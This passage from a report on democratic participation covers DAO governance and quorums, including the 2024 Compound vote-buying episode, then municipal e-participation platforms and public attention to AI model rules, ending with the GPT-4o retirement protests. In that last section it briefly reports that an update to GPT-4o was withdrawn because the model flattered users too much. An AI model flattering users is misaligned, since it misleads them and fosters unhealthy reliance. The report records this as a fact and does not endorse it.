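Concentrated power may also harm the organization. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* followed 570 DAOs from 2020 to 2024 and found that when voting power became one standard deviation more concentrated, weekly growth in users' deposits was 3.9 percentage points lower. The study controlled for lasting differences between DAOs, but something else could be causing both users to leave and small holders to stop voting. Sharma and colleagues studied 100 DAOs and found that power was less concentrated in those with wider participation, though this does not show which caused the other.

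### Why quorums fail

A quorum is hard to set when so few tokens are used to vote. Bancor, another cryptocurrency exchange, requires a quorum of 20% for proposals on certain fees and 35% for changes to its governance. MakerDAO, which runs a lending service, has no quorum and has argued that this encourages every holder to get involved, since a vote counts however few take part.

A quorum of 35% of all tokens issued would be impossible to meet in most large DAOs. In Pahari and colleagues' data, only six of the 36 DAOs with registration had that many tokens registered. In the other 30, a proposal would fail even if holders voted every registered token in favor.

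Quorums based on the number of tokens outstanding can also become harder to meet over time, even if nobody stops voting, because many DAOs release tokens to staff and investors over several years. At ENS, 37% of tokens were outstanding in September 2025 and another 49% were still locked. If ENS set its quorum as a share of outstanding tokens, the number of votes required would more than double by the time it had released the locked tokens. A quorum based on registered tokens would avoid this, but it would let a proposal pass with fewer votes whenever holders lost interest and withdrew their registration.

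Two DAOs, Lido and Frax, avoid the problem for some proposals by letting them pass unless enough members vote against them. Routine business can then continue when nobody votes. Harmful proposals also pass if nobody notices them, so only selected people may make proposals under this rule.

### Compound, July 2024

In July 2024 a group of token holders won a vote at Compound against strong opposition on its forum. Balietti and colleagues identify the group's leader as a large investor known as Humpy and say the proposal directed part of Compound's reserves to a vault that Humpy controlled. Pahari and colleagues reconstructed the vote from blockchain records and found that 29 addresses had obtained about 564,000 tokens through four exchanges over the previous four months. The addresses borrowed another 118,000 from Compound's own lending service. Forum members suspected that the group held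 only about 325,000.

The group had already lost votes on two similar proposals, and fewer people voted against each new one. Pahari and colleagues think opponents did not vote on the third because they expected it to fail too. Compound's running count would have encouraged this belief, since it showed fewer than 120,000 votes in favor until the last 34 minutes, when supporters cast another 563,591. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, with 682,191 in favor.

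The votes in favor came to 6.8% of the 10 million tokens Compound has issued, and turnout was between 13% and 14%. Opponents could have won with another 0.5% of the tokens. Their low estimate of p was reasonable given the count they could see, but the group had deliberately made that count misleading.

A quorum of supporting votes doesn't protect against a group that can buy enough tokens to meet it. Other rules might have helped. On the last day of voting, Lido accepts only votes against a proposal, and three DAOs extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches its quorum late. Some DAOs make holders lock up their tokens in order to vote, so that an attacker can't sell immediately afterward. Pahari and colleagues found no attacks of this kind on DAOs that did so. But locking has concentrated voting power in a new way, because many holders use intermediaries that lock tokens for them and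 keep the votes. One of these, Convex, controls 53% of the voting power at Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange.

Compound responded by giving someone the power to veto proposals. Vetoes and similar powers have worked elsewhere. Of ten known attempts to take over a DAO by acquiring tokens, five failed, all in DAOs where trusted people could block the proposal. But those people can also block a proposal most members want, as Wikimedia's board did with the Movement Charter.

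### When more voters make worse decisions

Strnad questions whether DAOs should try to raise participation. The argument applies to decisions that have a right answer, which in a DAO might be the option that raises the token's price most. Adding votes from people who are guessing can make a majority less reliable, and Strnad proves that adding votes from people who do better than guessing can also make it less reliable.

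Suppose three experts vote, and each has an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others. Their majority is right 89.6% of the time. If two people who each have a 55% chance of being right join them, the majority is right only 84.7% of the time. The newcomers do better than chance, but they can side with one expert who is wrong and outvote two who are right. In this example, they improve the result only if each is right more than two-thirds of the time.

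The problem comes from giving everyone equal weight. If each vote counted in proportion to ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is the voter's chance of being right, adding voters who were right at least half the time could never make the result worse. An expert in the example would then have about seven times the weight of a newcomer. Token holdings also weight votes, but they reflect wealth, which may have little to do with knowledge. Strnad therefore favors partial abstention, in which people who know less cast only some of their tokens.

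Partial abstention requires voters to judge their own competence accurately, which Strnad admits is a very strong assumption. The analysis also assumes everyone wants the DAO to make the right decision. But at Compound, a well-organized group wanted something that most people on the forum opposed. Opponents did not need expert knowledge to see what the proposal would do, and fewer than 50,000 additional votes from them would have stopped it.

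## Government e-participation platforms: turnout and who takes part

Unlike DAOs, which give the most votes to whoever owns the most tokens, governments that let the public decide things online usually give each resident one vote, and they can check voters against an official register. They also control roads, parks and laws, which most people care about more than a website's rules. Yet turnout on government platforms has ranged from less than 1% to 15% of people old enough to vote, and the number of online voters in one Brazilian city fell by 95% in seven years.

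### Decide Madrid: 28,000 proposals, two votes

Madrid opened the website Decide Madrid in September 2015, when residents were demanding more say in the city's decisions. Anyone who registers can propose a policy, and residents over 16 who have verified their identity can support it with a click. According to *Online platforms of public participation* (2020), a proposal has 12 months to win the support of 1% of eligible residents, which meant 27,622 people at the time. If it succeeds, the public debates it for 45 days and then votes. The threshold was originally 2%, or 53,760 people, according to D-CENT's *Madrid Decide*.

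*Expanding and Strengthening Engagement on Decide Madrid* (Noveck, Gambrell and colleagues, 2022) reports that only two of the more than 28,000 proposals made since the launch had reached the threshold. One was for a 14-point sustainability plan, and it led the city to create a climate monitoring commission in 2017. The other was for a single ticket for all public transportation, and the city government rejected it the same year. It could do so because Spain's constitution does not allow binding referendums, so even a successful vote is only advisory.

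*Interactive Discovery System for Direct Democracy* (2018) reports that both proposals appeared on the day the site opened, when they had few competitors. Later proposals competed with thousands of others. Users submitted an average of 6,190 a year from 2016 to 2018, and reading them all at 30 seconds each would take more than 50 hours a year, so most visitors see only what the site puts at the top of the list. The paper suggests that the site's ranking method made this problem worse because it was designed for news stories, which people lose interest in quickly. A petition that needs thousands of supporters has to stay visible for much longer.

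The total number of clicks limits how many proposals can succeed. Users clicked to support proposals 1,111,469 times in 2015 and 32,226 times in 2020. If users had coordinated perfectly, that would have been enough for 40 proposals to pass the 1% threshold in 2015 but only one in 2020.

In practice, users don't coordinate their clicks. Suppose instead that support follows Zipf's law, so the second most popular proposal gets half as many clicks as the first, the third gets a third as many, and so on. If there were roughly 6,000 proposals in 2015, as the evaluation's figures imply, four would have passed the 1% threshold. If the clicks of 2020 were spread over 1,190 proposals, the yearly average for 2019 to 2021, the most popular proposal would have received about 4,200, or 15% of what it needed.

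Noveck and colleagues think the high threshold discouraged people from taking part. They also blame duplicate proposals for splitting support. In 2021 two users separately proposed stricter fines for people who don't clean up after their dogs, and each proposal got just over 1,000 supporters. But a merged proposal would have had at most about 7% of the support it needed, so duplicates were a small part of the problem.

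Arana-Catania, van Lier and colleagues (2021), in *Citizen Participation and Machine Learning for a Better Democracy*, used language-processing tools to recommend proposals that a resident might like, combine similar ones and summarize the comments. Such tools can make proposals easier to find, but they can't raise anyone's confidence that the city will act. Noveck and colleagues advised Madrid to simplify the proposals feature or drop it, and to add a citizens' assembly.

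### Lower thresholds for UK petitions

The UK Parliament's petitions website requires support from a much smaller share of residents than Madrid's platform does. A petition with 10,000 signatures gets a written reply from the government, and Parliament considers one with 100,000 for a debate. Ten thousand people are about 0.02% of UK residents over 16, whereas Madrid's 1% rule would require more than half a million signatures in the UK. In Madrid, 0.02% of residents would be about 500 people, so both proposals about dog owners would have received a reply.

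Signatures are very unequally distributed. The Petitions Committee, the group of members of Parliament who oversee the site, publishes a list of petitions from the 2024–26 session. The first seven closed between April 30 and May 4, 2025:

| Petition | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Apply to rejoin the European Union | 136,650 |
| Decriminalize abortion | 103,653 |
| Teach food, farming and sustainability in schools | 14,480 |
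| Include nannies in the free childcare program | 2,257 |
| Fund surgery and therapy for survivors of female genital mutilation | 939 |
| Create a railcard for people over 30 | 863 |
| Keep the £3 limit on bus fares | 628 |

The top two petitions have 93% of the signatures. Seven petitions are too few to estimate the shape of the distribution, but the pattern resembles the heavy-tailed curves of online communities. Both top petitions concern issues that campaigns and newspapers had already told people about, so signers needed little time to decide. Few people had probably thought about a railcard for the over-30s, though many would benefit from one.

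A modest campaign can reach the lower threshold. In April 2026, UK Government and Parliament's *Petitions* listed 282 petitions that had received a reply and 20 that were waiting for one. Taiwan's government platform, Join, similarly promises an official reply to any proposal that gets 5,000 signatures, also about 0.02% of the population, within 60 days.

But a guaranteed reply can be a refusal, as in April 2026, when the UK government answered a petition against its agreement over the Chagos Islands by defending the agreement. *E-petitions to the UK Parliament from 2011 to 2019* points out that researchers had paid little attention to what these replies contain, so there is little evidence on how often petitioners get what they asked for.

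### Belo Horizonte's online budget, 2006 to 2013

In a participatory budget, residents decide how a government spends part of its money. Belo Horizonte, a Brazilian city of 2.4 million people, has run one through neighborhood meetings since 1993. In 2006 it added an online vote to reach young and middle-class residents, who rarely came to the meetings. Voters chose one of four public works projects in each of the city's nine districts, and the city set aside $12 million to build the winners.

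About 10% of the city's active voters took part, more than twice the share who attended the meetings. The table gives figures from *Sustaining a democratic innovation* (Coleman and Sampaio, 2016) for that vote and the next three.

| Year | Online voters | Participants in the meetings | What online voters had to do | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 172,938 | 38,302 | Enter a voter number | Wide coverage in the press and on radio and television |
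| 2008 | 124,320 | 34,693 | Also copy a series of random letters | Mass-media advertising, but less news interest |
| 2011 | 25,378 | 25,871 | Install a security app, enter two ID numbers, confirm an email address and state age and gender | Mainly online and by text message |
| 2013 | 8,900 | about 25,000 | Same as in 2011 | Television again, together with other city advertising |

The number of online voters in Belo Horizonte fell by 28% between the first and second votes, by 80% between the second and third, and by 65% between the third and fourth. If the electorate stayed the same size, turnout fell from 10% to about 0.5%. This is a much clearer example of turnout collapse than Facebook, where turnout was tiny from the start, or Debian, where it leveled off at around a third.

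City officials blamed the decline on stricter login rules. Belo Horizonte had introduced them after allegations that people were voting in other residents' names, so some early votes may have been fraudulent and the real decline may have been somewhat smaller. Residents complained online that the process had become too difficult, and the city official in charge said people may also have worried about their personal data. But the number of voters fell by almost two-thirds between 2011 and 2013, when the rules didn't change.

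Weaker publicity is another possible cause. The 2006 vote made news because no other Brazilian city had held one, but later votes could not be new in the same way. By 2011 the city relied largely on its own website and contact lists, which mostly reached people who had dealt with the city before. Officials said they had sent as many as 3 million text messages to more than a million phones. Even if every voter in 2011 came because of a text, that is up to 118 messages per voter. This is far fewer than the 3,000 emails per additional voter in Facebook's last vote, but still a weak response. Television advertising returned in 2013 but did not stop the decline.

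By 2011, the city had also broken its promise to build the most popular project of 2008, a plan to relieve traffic at São Vicente Square that received 48,000 votes. It still had not built the project by 2013. Coleman and Sampaio read all 1,227 messages on the vote's online forum from 2008 and all 1,143 from 2011. The share expressing confidence in having an influence fell from 35% to 8%, while the share expressing doubt rose from 4% to 15%. In 2011, 77 messages complained about the unbuilt project.

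The confident share was back at 39% in 2013, but the forum had only 189 messages that year, 34 of them from the city itself. Residents who no longer believed in the vote may have stopped writing, so the recovery doesn't show that trust had returned.

The projects on offer had also become less attractive. In 2011 residents could vote for security cameras or the repair of a single sidewalk, and one resident wrote that such mediocre projects "should not even be called options". The share of messages that simply endorsed a proposed project fell from 71% in 2008 to 37% in 2011. Residents gain less from winning when the projects are worse, and a vote is less likely to have any effect if winning projects go unbuilt.

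Between 2008 and 2011 all four things got worse at once, so it is impossible to tell from the voter numbers how much each contributed. Attendance at the neighborhood meetings fell by only 25% in those years, so most of the loss must have come from something specific to the online vote. In the last round, in 2013, logging in was no harder than before and the city had returned to television, so the broken promise and the poor options are the more likely reasons for that drop.

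### The clock-change consultation of 2018

From July 4 to August 16, 2018, the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws, ran an online questionnaire asking the public whether to stop changing the clocks twice a year. It drew 4,552,330 valid replies, the most any Commission consultation had ever received, and 84% favored ending the clock changes.

An issue that affects everyone's daily life can evidently draw far more participants than usual. The European Court of Auditors' *Have your say!* (2019) reports that the Commission's other consultations in 2017 and 2018 averaged about 2,000 participants. The question about clock changes was also unusually easy to answer, because everyone had experienced them and nobody needed to read a draft law.

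But 70% of the replies came from Germany, which has about 16% of the EU's population. The European Commission's *Public Consultation on EU Summertime Arrangements Report of Results* (2018) and the auditors give the following shares:

| Country | Replies | Share of the country's population |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 3.1 million | 3.8% |
| Austria | 259,000 | 2.9% |
| Luxembourg | less than 1% of all replies | close to 2% |
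| France | 393,000 | below 1% |
| All other member states | together about 15% of all replies | below 1% in each |

The African Courier reported a share of 0.89% for the EU as a whole. The Commission noticed the imbalance while the consultation was still open and paid for advertising in every member state except Germany and the United Kingdom, 26 countries in all. Replies from the 26 countries rose by around 30%, but the auditors found that the distribution stayed unbalanced to the end. They also looked at 26 other consultations and found that the same two countries had the most replies relative to population, Austria first and Germany second, so Germany's lead was not due only to the subject of clocks.

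Giving the smaller countries more weight would probably not have changed the result. Most respondents in every country wanted to end the clock change, except in Greece and Cyprus, which together have about 2% of the EU's population. Support for ending it was 95% in Finland and Poland.

Self-selection within each country is harder to correct. People who hate changing the clocks had much more reason to spend ten minutes on the questionnaire than people who don't mind. Even if Europeans were evenly divided, replies from 1.5% of those who wanted to end the change and 0.28% of the others would have produced an 84% majority for ending it. That gap in response rates is large, but both rates are so low that the replies alone can't rule it out. More than 90% of respondents rated the importance of getting their choice at 7 or higher on a scale from 0 to 10, as one would expect if mainly people with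 strong feelings took part.

The Commission's own report warned that the replies were not representative. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, nevertheless told German television that "if you ask the citizens, then you have to do what the citizens say". In September 2018 the Commission proposed to end the clock change. The auditors criticized the Commission for not telling people beforehand that their answers would be an important basis for a law. The questionnaire also did not explain what would happen if neighboring countries chose different times. With this information, some people who did not reply might have done so.

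### Demographic skew and skew in choices

Participant skew can mean that voters differ from everyone else in age, sex, education or income, or that they want different things. Either kind can occur without the other, so demographic differences alone don't show that the result of an online vote is wrong, although critics often assume they do.

Suppose that university graduates are 20% of a city's population and 40% of its voters. If 60% of graduates and 50% of everyone else support a proposal, it gets 54% of the vote, compared with 52% if everyone had voted. The error is only two points, although graduates have twice their fair share of the votes. In general, the error is

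(v − w)(a − b)

where v and w are the group's shares of the voters and of the population, and a and b are the levels of support inside and outside the group. When graduates and others agree, a equals b and the error is zero, however many graduates vote.

The formula assumes that voters within each group think like the non-voters in that group. If they don't, a vote can have no demographic skew and still badly misrepresent the population. Suppose that half of every age and education group wants a change, and that people who want it are three times as likely to vote. The voters then have the same mix of ages and education as the population, but 75% of them vote for the change. Statisticians can correct for too many graduates by giving each graduate's answer less weight, but they can't correct this error that way, because no demographic group has too many or too few voters.

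Participation in Decide Madrid is clearly skewed by age and sex. Noveck and colleagues found that fewer than 6% of users who gave their age were under 30. People aged 65 or older were 23% of the population but 12% of those who made proposals. Women outnumbered men among registered users, yet more than twice as many men as women took part in the site's debates. These figures exclude the third of users who did not state their age or sex, and they don't show whether younger residents or women would have supported different proposals.

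Rio Grande do Sul, a state of 11 million people in southern Brazil, holds the world's largest participatory budget vote. Residents can vote online or in person with identical ballots, so researchers could directly compare the choices of online and in-person voters. In June 2014, 1,315,593 people voted, or 15.2% of those aged 16 or older, and 255,751 of them voted online.

Online voting brought in people who would otherwise not have voted. Spada, Mellon, Peixoto and Sjoberg asked online voters in an earlier round in 2012 whether they would have taken part if they couldn't vote online. In *Effects of the internet on participation*, they estimate that the online option raised total turnout by 8.2% (a relative increase, not percentage points).

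The effect may have been larger in 2014. *Does Online Voting Change the Outcome?* reports that 69% of online voters in an exit poll said they would not have voted otherwise. If the same share held for all online voters, turnout would have been 13.2% without the online option, and online voting raised it by about 15%. But only 13% of online voters answered the poll, and people can't always tell what they would have done.

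To compare the two groups, the study combined this poll with interviews at 50 polling stations in the state capital, Porto Alegre. Online voters were more often male, under 30 and university educated. Other things being equal, people with an undergraduate degree were 20 percentage points more likely to have voted online than people with no schooling, and those with a postgraduate degree were 39 points more likely. Online voters also had higher incomes, but the gap was not statistically significant once the study controlled for education and the other differences.

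A separate telephone survey suggests that in-person voters had lower incomes than non-voters, and that online voters partly offset this skew. About 45% of online voters had an income above 1,500 reais, compared with 25% of in-person voters and 33% of non-voters. Combining online and in-person voters in their actual proportions gives 29%, which is closer to the figure for non-voters than the in-person figure is. These numbers are rough because the survey had a very low response rate and reached only 163 online voters.

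Online and in-person voters chose almost the same projects. The study used official vote counts rather than people's own reports of how they voted. For each of 440 projects on the state's regional ballots, it compared the share of online votes with the share of in-person votes. The in-person share explained 84% of the variation in the online share. The study also found no significant difference in support for the 44 projects that mainly help the poor, such as low-income housing, which a better-educated group might be expected to support less.

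One possible reason for this agreement is that public meetings had chosen the projects beforehand, which may have removed the most divisive ones. Another is that most of the projects were things nearly everyone wants, such as hospitals and police equipment.

According to the study, the most plausible explanation is that voters lacked information. Few had heard much about the projects, and there were no party labels. Graduates and non-graduates both tended to choose projects near the top of the ballot and projects with longer descriptions. Moving a project from first to twentieth place reduced its vote share by about 1.5 percentage points, and each extra 100 characters of description raised it by about one point. The two groups may therefore have agreed partly because neither knew enough for their different interests to affect their choices.

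If so, the finding may not apply to questions on which people already have firm opinions. The finding also covers only people who voted. The other 85% of the electorate could have wanted something else, and 78% of the non-voters in one phone survey didn't know about the vote.

### What helped to keep participation up

Madrid's residents lost interest in making proposals, but more of them took part in the participatory budget that the city runs on the same website. Participation in the budget rose from 45,000 people in 2015 to more than 90,000 in 2018, while the money available grew from 30 million to 100 million euros, according to Consul Democracy, the foundation that manages the software. The foundation has an interest in the platform's success, but the contrast with the proposals is clear.

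A budget vote avoids the main weakness of the proposals system. The projects with the most votes win however few people take part, so supporters don't have to reach a high threshold. The city also sets the money aside before the vote.

Belo Horizonte also had real money to spend, so a budget is not enough if the city fails to build what people choose. Madrid later ran the same risk. Noveck and colleagues report that by 2019 the city had carried out only around 15% of the winning projects. Democracy Technologies, an online magazine, reports that a new city government discarded 182 projects residents had already approved and halved the budget.

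Every year, residents of Reykjavík, Iceland, can suggest small improvements to their neighborhoods, such as playgrounds and cycle paths. Officials check what each idea would cost, and residents then divide a fixed budget of 300 million krónur among the feasible ones. *Online tools for public engagement* (2016) reports turnout of 8.1% in 2012 and 7.3% in 2015. Turnout fell more slowly than in Belo Horizonte, even though the money was only 0.35% of Reykjavík's city budget.

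Reykjavík accepts these ideas only during a yearly call, which limits the number that residents have to read at once. Sites that accept proposals all year can quickly collect more than anyone will read. *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation* (2026) counts 6,845 proposals on a Reykjavík site and 10,860 in Barcelona, whose platform runs on free software called Decidim. These totals show that people keep having ideas, but they don't show how many residents take part or whether anyone reads what the others have written. A site with 10,000 proposals and little turnout has the same problem as Madrid's.

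People also seem more willing to answer when a government asks them something specific. On Decide Madrid, the city consults residents about its own plans, such as taxi rules or air quality. Participation in these consultations rose from fewer than 400 people in 2019 to more than 21,000 in 2021, although the city held about the same number of consultations. Noveck and colleagues think residents expected the city to listen because it had asked the question. The pandemic probably also helped, since one popular consultation invited ideas for supporting neighbors during the lockdowns.

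Rio Grande do Sul had the highest turnout among these cases, at 15.2%, and four in five of its voters cast their ballots in person. The state put polling stations in busy places such as shopping centers and health centers, where staff approached passers-by and encouraged them to vote. It also sent emails and text messages to people who had voted before. Passers-by didn't have to hear about the vote in advance, find a website or remember a password, so voting took almost no effort. However, the state has to pay the staff, and people who stop for two minutes to vote have little time to study 20 projects.

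## How much AI users know and care about the rules for AI behavior

Voters could easily picture most items on the budget ballots in Rio Grande do Sul, such as hospitals and police equipment, but the rules for an AI model are much harder to picture. Polls in 2026 found that Americans overwhelmingly want rules for AI but rank AI low among the issues they care about, and there is little sign that many people know the existing rules.

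### What it takes to form an opinion

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its rules in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its model, Claude. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the January 2026 constitution has 79 pages and replaced a much shorter version from 2023. Reading all 79 pages at two minutes a page takes more than two and a half hours.

A reader who finishes such a document may still not know what the model will do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every rule and instruction has a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. Users can't override hard rules, but defaults apply only until someone asks for something else. For example, the model should usually make fun of a user who asks it to, because the rule against abuse is a default with low authority. In unclear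 cases, the model has to weigh several considerations. OpenAI admits that nobody can keep the full set of behaviors and their consequences in their head.

Claude's constitution is also hard to judge because it is abstract. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic used to train Claude on a list of simple principles, such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. The new document explains broad values that the model has to apply for itself, which Lawfare describes as guiding its responses without dictating exactly what it should do. Most people know whether they want less racist answers, but it is much harder to tell which of two descriptions of good judgment would lead a model to give better answers.

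Users can't learn much about the rules from experience, because they see only their own conversations. A rule about how to answer someone in distress may matter a lot, but its effects occur in other people's private chats. Even a user's own chats can mislead them. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen.

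OpenAI has also revised the Model Spec substantially since 2024. The document usually describes behavior that the company hopes to achieve within three months, so a user who tests a rule may be testing a model that doesn't follow it yet.

### Why one opinion is worth so little

Rational ignorance predicts that hardly anyone will make this effort. Suppose a million people vote on a change to the constitution, each vote has a 1 in 200,000 chance of deciding the outcome, and a user values their time at $15 an hour. Reading the document would take about $40 of that user's time, so it would be worthwhile only if the better rule were worth about $8 million to them. A survey gives each person no more influence, because one answer among 52,000 changes a percentage by about 0.002 points and the company can ignore the result.

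The personal benefit of a better rule is also small. A user who finds the default style too chatty can tell the model to be brief, or switch to a competitor's model. Hard rules mainly restrict requests that few people make. Users can't so easily escape the effects of other people's conversations, such as when a model helps someone spread false information. A user who cares about those effects has a better reason to vote, but the effects are also the hardest to learn about.

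### How many people have heard of the rules

No published poll appears to have asked people whether they have heard of or read the Model Spec or Claude's constitution. The best substitutes are polls that measure whether people know of the companies that wrote these documents.

Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) report in *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* that 74% of American registered voters had heard of OpenAI in March 2026 and 47% had heard of Anthropic. Only 1.8% claimed to know a made-up company, so few respondents were ticking names at random. People who don't know a company are unlikely to know its rules, so awareness of Claude's constitution was probably well below 47%. Awareness of Anthropic was about 12 percentage points higher among men than women, and 26 points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those with a high school education or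 less.

In early 2026, Anthropic was in a public dispute with the US Department of War over limits on the use of its models. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) found that 56% of adults had heard little or nothing about it, and only 12% had heard a lot. The poll took place on a single day in February, during the dispute, so awareness may have risen later.

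In a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 78% of Americans said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67% said they had used it at least a few times in the past month. Most Americans therefore use AI and could have an opinion about how a model treats them, even if they don't know that a company has written rules for how the model behaves.

### Wanting rules, wanting a say and making time for it

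People may want the public to have a say in AI without wanting to take part themselves, and those who would like to take part may never find the time. Polls often measure only whether people want the public to have a say, and some measure only support for stricter rules.

Voters can support public control over AI without making it a priority. In a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters, voters in both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*). But AI came last on a list of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was for Who Decides, an organization that the New York politician Alex Bores had just launched to "give the American people a say in how AI develops" (Gioino, 2026, *Give the American people a say in how AI develops*). The low ranking is more credible because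 the organization had an interest in the first result but not in the second. If the question offered only those two choices, the public was also an easy answer.

Two earlier polls also found that AI was not much on people's minds. In a January survey of 8,559 people by Blue Rose Research (2026), AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had risen more than that of any other issue over the past year. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) covers a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. Of these, 27% thought AI would likely cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The headline goes too far, because a voter who puts the cost of living and health care first may still care about AI. But people with limited time for politics will probably spend it on their top issues.

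Support for rules is much higher. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the country to set up guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

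Austin (2026) cites the 86% figure in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* to argue for more democratic control of AI. The figure is good evidence that officials who oppose such standards disagree with most of the public. It is weaker evidence that people want to help write the standards, since people can want strict rules for aircraft without wanting to vote on them. When Morning Consult asked whom people trusted with decisions about AI, an independent board of scientists or ethicists came first, with 22%.

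None of these figures measures how many people want a say themselves or would make time for it. A pollster could ask respondents whether they would spend an unpaid hour reading and commenting on a company's rules, then send the documents to those who agreed and count the replies. Far fewer people might reply than agreed to. In Facebook's 2009 vote, the main protest group had about four times as many members as there were voters.

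### Heavy users in the Anthropic Public Record

If few people vote on AI rules, those who use AI most are likely to be overrepresented. The best evidence on how their views differ from other people's is the Anthropic Public Record, a survey of 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over (Anthropic, 2026).

The polling company YouGov ran the survey from November 1 to December 11, 2025, using its opt-in panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys for payment. It aimed for about 1,000 people in most states and about 500 in several small ones, with quotas for age, gender, education and race or ethnicity. The sample was then weighted to match the population. The margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, but it doesn't cover differences between people who join online panels and people who don't. Panel members may well use AI more than others of the same age and education.

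About 6% of respondents, whom Anthropic calls integrated users, used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives. They were more often young, male, urban, employed and college educated than the public as a whole. They also worried less about each of the 20 harms on Anthropic's list, trusted AI companies more, and were much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. Yet 74% of them wanted the government to be involved in developing and regulating AI, compared with 71% of all respondents. They also had nearly the same views as everyone else on how heavily the government should be involved in eight areas, such as privacy and child safety.

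An open vote dominated by these users could therefore match public opinion on one question but not on another. Suppose integrated users cast 60% of the votes, ten times their share of the population. If they and the other voters held the views the survey found, support for government involvement would be 72.7% instead of 71%. The same voters could produce a result far from public opinion on slowing AI development.

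In the survey, 56% of all respondents worried that AI would leave people unable to think for themselves, but only 46% of those who used AI daily at work did. If only these daily users voted, most voters would not share that worry. That could affect a rule on whether a model should encourage students to try a problem before it gives them the answer.

These estimates would be wrong if the heavy users who vote differ from those who don't, for example because the voters are angry about a change. The survey is also a year old, and as more people use AI every day, daily users will probably become more like the rest of the population.

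### The protests over GPT-4o

AI users can mobilize quickly when a company changes something they care about. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and many people had grown attached to its warm style. Thousands protested within hours, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. About 27% expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. Among posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 28% demanded rights or a voice, compared with 15% of other posts. Of the 31 posts with the strongest language, such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 made such demands. Lai treats this only as an association,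 but it suggests that taking away an option can make people care about how a company makes decisions.

Wu followed the hashtag until March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. About half made a specific demand. Of these, 46% asked OpenAI to explain or take responsibility for its decisions, and 42% asked for access to the model. The percentages are rough because GPT-4o mini sorted the posts, and Wu hasn't finished checking its reliability.

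On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. Posting peaked around the retirement, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models had better personalities, partly thanks to the earlier feedback, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The 0.1% may understate the model's appeal, because only paying subscribers could still select it, and they had to choose it over the standard model.

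These protesters faced almost none of the obstacles described above. They had noticed the change in their own conversations, so they didn't need to read anything to understand it, and they knew exactly what they wanted. OpenAI's quick retreat in August also gave them reason to hope that another protest would work. People asked to vote on a revision to page 40 of a specification would have none of these advantages. The protests show that people can care a lot about AI behavior when they lose something they use every day, but they give little reason to expect the same interest in a vote on general principles.

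The number of posts was a poor guide to how many people the decision affected. Posting peaked in February, when far fewer people were using GPT-4o than in August. A small group also wrote many of the posts. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and the ten most active wrote 28% of them. In Wu's data, 6,270 accounts posted about ten times each.

The 6,270 were a tiny minority of all users but may have been a substantial share of those with something to lose. They amount to 0.006% of 100 million daily users, which is lower than the turnout in any of Facebook's votes. But they are about 6% of the 100,000 people who were still using GPT-4o each day, which would be remarkably high for a protest on a single website. The 6% is only a rough guide, since the posts cover eight months and some may have come from people who had stopped using the model.

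Those people had a good claim to be heard about losing a tool they relied on, but they did not represent all users. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much, and it later presented GPT-5 as less likely to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. Users whom the change protected had little reason to campaign for it and might not have noticed the benefit. A company that set its rules by listening to protests would therefore hear mostly from people who had lost something.

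### Is it fair to ask everyone to help?

Some critics think low interest is a reason not to ask the public at all. In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that broad participation takes a lot of time and money and can create injustices of its own. People with two jobs or small children have the least time to take part, so a process meant to include them may give more power to people with free time. Himmelreich would rather make the government bodies that already oversee technology more democratic.

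If 100 million users each spent two hours and 38 minutes reading Claude's constitution, it would take them 263 million hours in total, or about 130,000 years of full-time work. They would have to read it again after every major revision, and other companies have their own rules to read.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) calls this the "busy lives critique" and replies that democratic control of AI doesn't require everyone to be interested all the time. If 100 people read the constitution on behalf of the rest, they would need only 263 hours in total, and a company could easily pay them. This answers the objection about wasted time, but it answers the one about fairness only if the 100 include busy people, which is unlikely if the readers are unpaid volunteers.

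*The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces, accepts that participation is costly but points out that cities already pay for consultations on roads and buildings. It recommends spending more where the risks are higher, and comparing the cost with the harm that a badly chosen system could do. It would also leave technical details to experts and ask residents only about aims, limits and acceptable risks. People would then not need to learn how a model works, but those judging Claude's constitution would still have to predict what its broad aims would mean in practice, which is the hardest part.

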